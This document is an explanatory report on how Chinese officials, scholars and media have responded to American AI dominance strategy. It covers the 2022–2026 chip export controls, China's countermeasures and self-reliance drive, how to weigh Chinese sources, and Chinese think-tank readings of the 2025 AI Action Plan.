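# Chinese responses to American strategies of AI dominance

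## American AI dominance policy and who speaks for China

Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep and widen its lead over China in artificial intelligence (AI), mainly by restricting the sale of advanced computer chips. In 2025 the Trump administration added the aim of getting other countries to build on American AI technology, and it calls the two aims together "dominance". Chinese officials, soldiers, scholars and journalists have commented on each American move, and the Chinese government has responded with industrial plans, its own export restrictions and, at times, talks.

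Observers disagree about what American pressure has achieved. It may have pushed China towards self-reliance, the policy of replacing foreign technology that another state could cut off. It may also have sped up China's development and deployment of AI, or made Chinese leaders readier to negotiate. Its effects are hard to isolate because some of China's policy predates it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), China's plan to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030 dates from 2014, four years before Washington began to tighten its chip controls.

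### The stages of American policy

The first Trump administration targeted Chinese companies individually. Its Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip design firm, on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive controlled American goods only under licence. The department later added other Chinese companies. In 2020 the department also began to require a licence for chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment.

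The Biden administration shifted from restricting companies to restricting technologies. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them to all of China. It tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The administration called this approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies. Cai Cuihong, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, described the change in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn. She said Trump's first administration focused on who might obtain a technology, while Biden's focused on what limits China's AI capability. She added that the yard kept growing, and the American record supports this. By January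 2025 BIS had added controls on memory chips and more kinds of machinery, along with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into three tiers.

The second Trump administration rescinded the Diffusion Rule, and in July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that made dominance the stated goal. According to Just Security's *The AI Action Plans*, the plan has the government help sell packages of American chips, models and software abroad, with priority for countries that align their export controls with Washington's. Cai sees no relaxation towards China in any of this. That judgement fits the export plan better than the chip rules, which the administration both tightened and loosened in 2025. It had begun to trade looser controls for concessions and revenue. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS lifted licence requirements on chip design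 software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms, and it approved sales of one Nvidia chip on condition that the US government received 15% of the proceeds.

In mid-November 2026 the administration tightened its chip export controls again, this time targeting remote access, through which Chinese companies could rent computing power from third-country data centres that run on American chips. BIS (2026) announced the rule and stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia,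 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

### How the chip controls work

Training and running an AI model both require enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations. An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), performs many of them in parallel. The capacity to do this, known as compute, limits how large a model a company can train and how many customers it can serve. American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second rates 8,000, as does one that performs 500 trillion 16-bit operations. Algorithms spread through papers and published code, but only a handful of factories make the best chips, which makes chips a convenient means of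 applying pressure.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to an AI processor and supplies data fast enough that the processor does not have to wait for it. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. After the first two rounds of US export controls, Chinese chip designers could still buy HBM from these companies in large volumes. Rules issued in December 2024 closed this gap for any memory that moves more than 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

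Chipmaking equipment matters because a country with the right machines can make the chips itself. China's leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. It has made fairly advanced chips for Huawei by using an older generation of machines to expose the same layer several times, a technique called multipatterning. BIS wrote several of its 2024 restrictions expressly to make that technique harder.

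These export controls legally require exporters to get a licence rather than banning exports outright. Officials review applications with a "presumption of denial". A later administration can therefore allow exports by granting licences, without needing Congress to change the law.

The rules also apply to goods that no American company made. A foreign product falls under American controls if it has enough American content, in most cases 25% of its value. In defined cases, the controls also cover products that a foreign factory makes with American equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such equipment, and the United States used this rule in 2020 to stop Taiwan's TSMC from manufacturing Huawei's chips. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to chipmaking machines that contain a chip made with American equipment. CSIS points out that almost any chipmaking machine in the world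 could qualify. Japanese and Dutch firms are exempt when they export from their home countries, provided that their governments apply equivalent controls. South Korea had no such controls and got no exemption.

Enforcement depends on companies that do business in the United States and allied countries fearing penalties. American officials do not expect Chinese firms inside China to comply. BIS has only a few hundred employees for this work. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others had kept buying American equipment through shell companies.

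### Who handles AI and the United States in Beijing

Several Chinese government bodies share responsibility for AI policy. Sheehan mapped their roles in mid-2026 in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, warning that parts of his map are informed speculation. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the major development plans, including AI Plus, the 2025 programme for spreading AI through industry, services and administration. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, leads the work on AI Plus and coordinates AI policy across the ministries, a role it took on after ChatGPT's debut and that the leadership never made public. The Cyberspace Administration of China writes most of the binding rules. For years it focused mainly on political content, but it and the bodies under it have recently turned to cyberattacks and loss of human control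 as well. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on research strategy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses and standards.

Other offices handle relations with Washington. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers China's export controls and responds to American ones. The Foreign Ministry leads on AI diplomacy, and the head of its arms control department holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. Vice Premier He Lifeng, a Politburo member who once ran the NDRC, manages economic relations with the United States and is the usual counterpart of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, helps test models for cyber vulnerabilities.

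American negotiators face a recurring difficulty, according to Sheehan, because the Chinese officials best placed to talk to them often lack power, while those with power often lack the experience or inclination to do so. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that neither China nor the United States has a body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

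### How much weight a Chinese source can bear

Foreign reports often attribute one newspaper columnist's views to "China". *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (The China Project, 2017) cites a Guardian headline about taking Taiwan by force that was based on a single Global Times editorial. It recommends instead the rule of Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst and scholar of Chinese elite politics, that a comment has as much authority as its issuer has rank in the institutional hierarchy. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang, 2025) ranks party texts similarly, and *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, from the German institute MERICS, sorts think tanks by their closeness to the state. Together they suggest roughly this ranking, from most to least authoritative.

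| Source | For whom it speaks | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping's speeches, Politburo and Central Committee texts | The party leadership | Settled policy, without the debate that preceded it |
| Ministry statements | The ministry, within its own field | The official position, and measures under threat or in force |
| People's Daily commentaries | The party's main newspaper, with large differences by type of article | The line that officials should repeat |
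| Institutes attached to ministries | Advisers inside the system | Arguments close to policy |
| University centres | Scholars under a university's party committee | Analysis with somewhat more latitude |
| Global Times editorials | A commercial newspaper under the People's Daily | Nationalist mood, and sometimes a deliberate signal |
| Individual scholars | Themselves | The range of opinion that censors allow |

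A text's rank measures how far it commits the state, but is a poor guide to its candour. A professor near the bottom of the table may explain a policy better than the ministry in charge of it. The ranking also has exceptions. The Central Committee approves formal People's Daily editorials, so they outrank any ministry, whereas a signed article in the same paper may not commit the state at all. Specialists disagree about how much authority to give the paper's commentaries on foreign affairs under the pen name Zhong Sheng. Wang treats them as authoritative, if often alarmist. Michael Swaine, who had publicised Miller's scheme, later downgraded them to the upper end of the non-authoritative category.

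Just Security notes that China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 was released through a conference in Shanghai, not directly by the government. It may therefore be less of a counterpart to the White House plan than its title suggests.

The China Institute of International Studies belongs to the Foreign Ministry, which staffs its leadership with former ambassadors. *Chinese Think Tank Profiled by DNI Open Source Center* (Aftergood 2011) quotes an American government profile that ties the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) to China's top intelligence agency, a link that Chinese media seldom mention. According to MERICS, institutes of this kind have the most direct influence on policy and work under the tightest control, and much of their research stays internal. University scholars are less closely tied to the government, though they sit on advisory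 bodies and write commissioned studies, as War on the Rocks describes. Cai's interview is a fairly typical example of their views. She criticises American policy throughout, but also says that Chinese models still trail the best American ones and that outside pressure could just as well entrench the gap.

The Global Times is the hardest outlet to judge as a voice of the government. Miller held that nothing in it is authoritative in any meaningful sense, because it is a commercial product. The Australian Institute of International Affairs, in *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”*, agrees that the newspaper finances itself but finds that the propaganda system has used it to send deliberately vague signals. A workable compromise comes from the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, who told The China Project that early nationalist commentary indicates domestic pressure on the government,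 and that the government has chosen to allow it.

### What published texts leave out

Chinese officials argue about policy in internal channels and publish the result. Wang calls the public record the polished outer layer of the system and warns that uncritical readers will conclude that policy never changes. Once the leadership chooses a set phrase, officials show loyalty by repeating it word for word. Fifty articles praising self-reliance may therefore be evidence of a single decision that officials are repeating out of obedience. Counting words does not solve this problem. Analysts emphasized that "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one, although a party newspaper had warned its readers against this method years earlier.

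Open criticism is risky, so silence is weak evidence of agreement, particularly on a policy that Xi has personally championed. The authorities forced the Unirule Institute, a well-known liberal think tank, to close in 2019, and scholars risk their careers by straying too far from the official position. Some still dissent in public, and MERICS offers three explanations for those who escape punishment: they are brave, the state finds their dissent useful, or the state arranged it. Outsiders can rarely tell which explanation applies.

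Readers who don't know Chinese see only what someone chose to translate, and the most striking passages spread most widely. Ambiguous words can also mislead them. Sheehan pointed out to Grace Shao that *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a translation can turn a sentence about hostile foreign powers into one about accident-prone AI systems, or the reverse.

Texts for foreigners also differ from texts for Chinese readers. On 6 March 2023, Xi told a political advisory body that the West, led by the United States, had pursued "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China (translation carried by the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK, 2023). *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech* (Wong, Zhai and Areddy, 2023) noted that he had seldom criticised the United States so directly in public. The People's Daily put the accusation on its front page, but the state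 news agency Xinhua left it out of its English version of the same article.

The text for foreign readers can also be the harsher one. On 17 November 2026 the Foreign Ministry called the new remote-access rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", as Xinhua reported in *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and promised unspecified steps. MOFCOM's answer the same day deserves closer reading because MOFCOM would be the ministry to retaliate. The business news site 每经网 printed it in full as *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026), a neutral headline about a spokesperson answering a question on the American measures. The spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls and departing from what the two presidents had agreed, then hoped it would return to consultation. The spokesperson threatened countermeasures only in the last sentence, and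 only if the United States insisted on going its own way.

The Global Times published the same answer in English as *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), translated almost word for word. But its editors put "vows firm countermeasures" in the headline without the condition, and didn't mention the hope for consultation until the fifth paragraph. The ministry took the same position in both languages, and the stronger tone in English came from the newspaper, which does not speak for the ministry.

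## The October 2022 chip controls and the drive for self-reliance

The rules that BIS issued on 7 October 2022 covered parts for Chinese supercomputers as well as AI chips and chipmaking machines. According to *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), suppliers needed a licence to serve any plant in China that made processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM working memory at 18 nanometres or below, or flash storage chips with 128 layers or more. Officials would by default deny licences for Chinese-owned plants and judge foreign-owned ones case by case. From 12 October, Americans also needed a licence to help such plants develop or produce chips, even if they supplied no American goods.

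The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia kept its Chinese customers by designing the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections but about the same AI calculation speed as the models they replaced. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Orrick's *U.S. Expands China-Related Export Controls Regarding Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains that BIS wanted to prevent buyers from combining many smaller chips into a system as powerful as one built from restricted chips. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres escaped the 2022 rule. Its density of about 6.7 brings it under the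 2023 rule, which restricts data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

The 2023 update also required a licence to sell restricted chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever the chips were delivered. In the same announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), BIS asked for comments on the risks of cloud providers, a gap in the rules that it tried to close three years later with the remote-access rule. A third round of controls followed on 2 December 2024. Besides the memory restrictions, it included new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and 140 additions to the Entity List, according to the law firm Thompson Hine.

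The US government's stated aims for the controls broadened over time. In October 2022 BIS cited military and human rights concerns, saying that China used advanced chips to design weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. But three weeks earlier Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a more general aim (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. By 2024 BIS wanted to ["further impair"](#) China's ability to make advanced chips.

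BIS announced that third round in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm advising exporters, listed two aims, to delay China's advanced AI and to impair its domestic chip industry. Another firm advising exporters, WilmerHale, identified the main target in *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing* (2024) as China's attempt to build an "independent and controllable" chip industry to support its military. By then, Washington was openly trying to prevent the self-reliance that critics said its first two rounds had encouraged.

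### How Chinese officials read the controls

On 13 September 2022, after Reuters reported that new restrictions were coming, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the United States wanted to keep China and other developing countries permanently at the lower end of the industrial chain, according to Asia News Network's *US' planned curbs on chip exports seen as tech hegemony* (2022). The day after the rules came out in October, she accused Washington of protecting its "sci-tech hegemony" and predicted that the controls would backfire, The Independent reported. She also said they would not stop China's development, according to Asia Business Daily. MOFCOM was still making that argument in late 2023, and added that American companies would merely lose the Chinese market.

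MOFCOM's first response was milder in places. BIS had removed nine Chinese organisations from its Unverified List, which names foreign buyers whose identity or use of American goods it cannot confirm, and added 31 others. Liu (2022), in *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls*, quotes a ministry official who welcomed the nine removals as proof that the two governments could solve such problems together, before condemning the rest. The China Semiconductor Industry Association was milder still, worrying about uncertainty and lost trust among chip companies and asking Washington to return to the industry's international forums. The association said it "opposes" the rules in the Chinese text of its statement, but that it is "disappointed" in the English version underneath. Neither body threatened retaliation in these statements.

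Some of China's official argument fits poorly with its practice. At a Foreign Ministry press conference on 14 October 2022, Mao said that supply chains result from market forces and business choices. But Beijing had been trying to steer those choices for years. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), the American chip industry's lobby group, China's 2014 chip guidelines called on state-owned companies to use their purchasing to support the plan.

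On 12 December 2022 China filed a complaint against the controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO). China's Ministry of Commerce called them "a typical practice of trade protectionism" and accused Washington of stretching the notion of national security (Wang, *China files WTO suit against US over chip export controls*). The complaint concerned export restrictions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Taipei Times, 2023). Kanth (2022), in *Trade*, mistakenly presents it as a challenge to the CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidises domestic chip factories, though China had criticised those subsidies in other WTO meetings.

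RTHK's *China starts WTO action against US chip curbs* (2022) reported the American government's reply that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security. China had some legal grounds for disagreeing, because days earlier a WTO panel had rejected the same defence for Trump's steel and aluminium tariffs, finding that the United States had not imposed them in wartime or a comparable emergency. According to China Daily, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said this showed that the security exception was no "safe haven" for protectionism. But Washington dismissed the steel ruling, and it could have stalled a chip ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which had no judges because the United States had blocked their appointment. The WTO listed the chip case as still in consultations at the end of 2022. In practice, the case served China by putting its objection on record and presenting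 China as the defender of trade rules.

Xi's charge of "containment, encirclement and suppression" in March 2023 is the most authoritative Chinese statement on American pressure from this period, but it is weaker evidence about the chip controls than its fame suggests. Chinese state television's account of the speech does not mention chips. Xi was reviewing the five years since the party congress of October 2017, a period that also included the tariffs and the Huawei restrictions, and he listed the pandemic and a slowing economy among China's other difficulties. He was speaking to private business owners, and asked those with the means to do more for technological self-reliance. A day earlier, according to a Chinese record of the meeting, he had told delegates from Jiangsu province that faster progress towards self-reliance was the necessary path to high-quality development.

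In *Xi accuses Biden of a 'containment' strategy that poses 'unprecedented, severe challenges'* (McDonald, 2023), Shi Yinhong, an international relations scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, said that only the tone was new and that the substance was China's long-term stance. A State Department spokesman denied in the same article that the United States wanted to hold China back. That denial is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's speech, at least for advanced chips.

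### Countermeasures and money

In 2023 China acted directly against an American chip company for the first time. The Cyberspace Administration opened a security review of Micron, the American memory maker, on 31 March. On 21 May it told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. It cited serious security problems but published no technical evidence, and it did not describe the decision as retaliation. Micron estimated that the decision put a low-double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue at risk. China could do without these purchases because buyers could get memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Chinese companies instead.

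On 3 July 2023 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium from 1 August. Manufacturers use the two metals in radio chips, fibre optics and infrared lenses, and China refines nearly all the world's gallium. Licensing let the ministry slow or refuse shipments without declaring a ban, much as American licensing rules let the US government do.

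China banned critical mineral exports to the United States on 3 December 2024, one day after the third round of American chip controls (Trivium China, *Beijing bans critical mineral exports to US*, 2024). Under the notice, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States are "in principle" not permitted (translation by Georgetown University's CSET, 2024). China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) also threatened legal action against anyone in a third country who passed the Chinese materials on to American buyers. Two years earlier, China had told the WTO that American rules of this kind infringed other countries' sovereignty.

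The economic damage was modest. Fastmarkets' *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls* reports that the US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban on both metals could cost the American economy about $3.4 billion in output. That is roughly 0.01 per cent of American GDP. MOFCOM suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a truce that resulted more from its restrictions on rare earths than from the ban.

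The best-known symbol of self-reliance is Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Huawei began selling it on 29 August 2023, while the American commerce secretary was visiting China. American sanctions had earlier crippled Huawei's phone business, so many Chinese commentators took the phone as proof that the controls had failed. But it is poor evidence about the October 2022 rules, because the consultancy TechInsights had found a SMIC chip of the 7-nanometre class in a bitcoin-mining machine three months before them, in July 2022. SMIC also depended on foreign machines to make the phone's chip.

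The state then put more money into the chip industry. Its national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund, raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase in 2014 and about 204 billion in its second in 2019. The third phase, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two combined. The six largest state banks invested in the fund for the first time in this phase.

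On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, held a study session on AI. Xi told them to face up to the gaps with other countries and to concentrate resources on high-end chips and basic software. He wanted an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software. American lawyers had used the same phrase to describe the target of the 2024 controls. Xi also called for a focus on applications, and the AI Plus plan expanded on this that August.

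### Did the controls cause self-reliance?

China's goal of self-reliance predates the October 2022 controls. According to SIA, the 2014 chip plan called for a $150 billion fund. SIA has an interest in portraying Chinese subsidies as large, and the national fund's first phase raised only about $22 billion, but the ambition is not in doubt. Made in China 2025, the 2015 industrial plan, aimed for 70% domestic content in core components and basic materials by 2025. In April 2016, Xi described dependence on others for core technology as China's greatest hidden danger. The 2017 AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030.

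American action before 2022 had already made that danger concrete. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, for breaking the terms of a sanctions settlement. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks and resumed them only after agreeing to pay a $1 billion fine. That May, Xi told China's leading scientists that key technologies could not be bought or begged for. In October 2018, at a Politburo session on AI, he said that China must keep the core technologies of AI firmly in its own hands. His message in April 2025 was more specific about chips, but the policy was recognisably the same. The goal of self-reliance therefore predates the 2022 controls, although they may well have made it harder for any official to argue against it.

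The effect on spending is harder to judge. The third phase of the Big Fund was about 70% larger than the second, so the controls may have increased the government's willingness to pay. But the second phase, which predates the controls, was already almost 50% larger than the first. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official, said that Xi would have called for domestic chips in any case. Without American restrictions, Edelman said, Xi might have lacked the political support for such a costly investment, though he added that we may never know.

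The controls probably affected private companies most, which had little commercial reason to choose a Chinese AI chip while they could buy Nvidia's. In August 2023 the search company Baidu ordered 1,600 AI chips from Huawei for about 450 million yuan (some $62 million), according to Reuters. The order was small, but Baidu had long been an Nvidia customer and was preparing for tighter American rules. The same month the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Fear of losing access led companies to stockpile American chips while trying out Chinese ones, and most of the money went to Nvidia. Patriotism or party instructions alone would not easily explain that pattern.

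Chinese developers provide some of the best evidence that the controls slowed them. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told a Chinese technology publication in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the embargo on high-end chips was. He had no obvious reason to overstate the effect of American policy. Kyle Chan, a China technology specialist at Brookings, also finds that limited compute makes it harder for Chinese companies to train models on the same scale as American companies.

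DeepSeek is also the favourite example of those who think the controls backfired, because its V3 and R1 models came close to the best American ones with far less compute. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek relied on the H800, which Nvidia designed to fit under the 2022 threshold. DeepSeek may have become more efficient because of the controls, but it also benefited from a loophole that BIS closed only in October 2023.

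Jin and colleagues offer more systematic evidence that American policy spurred Chinese work on AI. They measured how often developers "forked" code projects related to language models (made their own copies to modify) in the weeks around major American policy events. Forks of projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, against 0.012 for projects associated with the United States. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to compute. After 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards compressing models and running them efficiently, relative to American researchers.

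This association does not prove causation. The rise amounts to about one extra fork a week for every seven projects. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first controls, and OpenAI did not offer it in China, so Chinese developers had another reason to turn to models they could download. They also adopted American open models in large numbers. Using a downloaded American model protects a company from losing access, but it isn't self-reliance in the sense of replacing foreign technology. On hardware, Jin and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the restrictions appear to have encouraged Chinese companies to switch to domestic technology.

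Chan thinks the controls limit Chinese AI companies in the near term but give the chip industry a reason to rebuild the whole supply chain at home over the longer term. He doubts that Huawei's individual chips will ever match Nvidia's, but thinks China may produce chips good enough to run AI models at scale. Cai similarly told Guancha.cn that she expects higher costs first, substitution in the medium term, and a leap in capability only after a long process, if at all. If they are right, the harm to China would be more visible than any eventual benefit in the first four years of controls.

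## How Chinese think tanks read America's AI Action Plan

For almost three years, Chinese analysts had to infer American aims in AI mainly from export rules and the speeches that went with them. On 23 July 2025 the White House stated its aim outright in its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". *America's AI Action Plan* declares in its first sentence that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance". Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* notes that the administration also wrote of "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. In the plan's introduction, the White House argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economically and militarily (annotated in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). By this reasoning, the race includes competing for foreign customers.

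### What Washington wants from other countries

The first two parts of the plan deal with innovation and infrastructure at home, and the third with diplomacy and security. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, offers to export the full American "stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to every country willing to join America's AI alliance. The Commerce Department is to collect proposals from groups of companies and choose among them. The State Department, the Export-Import Bank and the government's development finance agency are then to help close the deals. The White House fears that countries unable to buy American technology will turn to America's rivals.

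The administration wants to deny adversaries computing power. It proposes using location checks in advanced chips to confirm they are not in "countries of concern", and having intelligence officials help trace diverted shipments. It also wants new controls on the sub-systems of chipmaking machines, because existing rules mostly cover the major machines. It wants allies to adopt the American controls and not "backfill", meaning sell China what American companies may not. Those that refuse could face secondary tariffs, or the rule that extends American controls to foreign-made goods.

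This third part mentions China only when it discusses international bodies. The administration complains that too much of the AI work at the United Nations, the OECD, the International Telecommunication Union and similar organisations promotes burdensome rules, or shows the influence of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It proposes only that American diplomats and trade officials argue for rules that favour innovation and "counter authoritarian influence".

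### Domestic deregulation or a contest for the world market

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, read the plan chiefly as domestic policy. *Behind America's New AI Policy* (Xiao, 2025) begins with deregulation. Washington would direct federal money away from states with restrictive AI laws, and Xiao expected a shift to "permissionless innovation", in which companies do not wait for regulators' approval. The paper then discusses data centres, including faster permits, looser environmental rules and a target of quadrupling nuclear output within 25 years. It also covers the effort to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States.

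Xiao attributes much of this to the "tech right", a movement of conservative Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and investors who favour free markets and oppose what they call woke culture. One of them, the venture capitalist David Sacks, played a central part in drafting the plan. This explains the chapters on regulation well, but it explains export controls less well because they are hardly libertarian, and Xiao says almost nothing about them. The essay, written in English for the website China-US Focus, does not mention China.

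Cai Cuihong of Fudan University starts from foreign policy instead. In an August 2026 interview with Guancha.cn, she said American policy first moved from restricting companies to restricting capability, and has now entered a third stage. In her account, the second Trump administration has kept both kinds of restriction but also competes over the global AI ecosystem by trying to get other countries to adopt American systems and standards. Cai thinks all three administrations assumed that China is the United States' most important competitor in AI.

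*From Technology to Power* (Cai and Wang Yibo, 2026), written for Chinese academic readers, describes a sharper break with earlier policy. It argues that Obama, Biden and Trump in his first term all treated AI as a technology to promote and regulate, while Trump in his second term treats leadership in AI as a form of national power and a display of his own power. Cai and Wang list the foreign initiatives that followed the plan. In December 2025 Washington launched Pax Silica, a scheme to secure minerals and chips with partner countries. In February 2026 it proposed a "Tech Corps" to help developing countries adopt American AI, and in March the Commerce Department invited companies to submit full-stack export packages. A government now qualifies as a partner by using American technology and following American export rules, whether or not it is a democracy. Because data centres and chips are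 hard to replace once installed, Cai and Wang expect customers to become dependent on the United States.

Huang Ping, a scholar of innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, writes in a September 2025 essay that Washington wants to make AI a new kind of "colonial" tool, forcing other countries to obey its rules by controlling chips, models and the interfaces through which customers reach them. The essay is translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*.

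The plan partly supports these readings, since the White House ties exports to an alliance and threatens allies that sell to China. But it also encourages American companies to publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. That gives the supplier much less control than Huang describes. The White House makes the same accusation against its rivals, warning that they could make American allies dependent on their technology. Cai and Wang do not name a country that has bought a complete American package. The Commerce Department's invitation came eight months after the plan, so the export drive was still largely an ambition in the spring of 2026.

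### Whether the strategy is coherent

In *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (2025), Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue of Tongji University in Shanghai distinguish three competing logics in the strategy: a market logic that requires openness, a nationalist logic that requires protection and a security logic that requires control. They write that the three reinforce one another up to a point, but that success depends on balancing them. They see a similar tension in AI safety. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future, while the White House budget office kept some risk-management rules for federal agencies.

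Cai Cuihong and Wang conclude that Trump treats AI companies according to a single logic, freeing those that add to his power and restraining those that threaten it. Their example is Anthropic. In March 2026 the company objected to the use of its models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. In April it developed Claude Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into complete attacks with little guidance. By May, according to the New York Times, the administration was considering government review of new models.

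The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost anything. Niu Dongfang (2026) recounts in *US AI Control Policy and the Risks to Companies Going Abroad* that later in May the administration postponed or revised the planned order on model reviews, saying it did not want to weaken the American lead. A desire for power would explain the postponement just as well as the proposal. Niu, who teaches at the Shanghai University of International Business and Economics, concludes more narrowly that when safety reviews might delay American companies, Washington prioritizes staying ahead and puts the pressure on Chinese companies and their foreign partners instead.

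Later US policy on chips supports Lu and Cai Yue's view. The plan called for denying adversaries advanced computing power. Six months later, Washington agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, and put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that pass through the United States on their way to other markets. Niu interprets this as a move from cutting China off to "controlled access", which eases the commercial pressure on Nvidia and AMD while keeping the newest chips out of China's reach. The plan doesn't include this compromise between commercial and security aims.

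Peng Pei of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank under the city government, gives these shifts less weight. In *Analysis of the Current State of the US AI Industry*, Peng (2026) argues that every administration has kept the same general direction of stronger innovation at home and export controls abroad. This is true in general terms, but too broad to predict which chips Chinese companies could buy in 2026.

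Lu and Cai Yue make the better argument about coherence, but their facts need checking. They say Trump tightened the Buy American rules in February 2024, when Biden was president. They also say, without citing a source, that the Commerce Department began requiring licences for cloud computing in March 2025. If it had, BIS would have had much less need for the remote-access rule it issued in November 2026.

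### Power supply, public distrust and party division

Nearly all these authors see electricity as an American weakness. The White House does too, and says in the plan's summary that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. China generates 2.3 times as much electricity as the United States, according to *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026), a Caixin commentary by Luo Zhiheng, chief economist of Yuekai Securities. Lu and Cai Yue cite an American laboratory's projection that data centres will account for 6.7% to 12% of US electricity demand by 2028.

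Cai told Guancha.cn that the difficulty is timing, because companies replace models and chips quickly but need years to build power plants and grids. Cai and Wang report that in April 2026 the Trump administration tried to shorten the wait by using the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry towards national security needs, to support energy projects. Electricity may limit how quickly American companies expand, but none of these authors estimates how much the shortage has reduced the companies' computing power.

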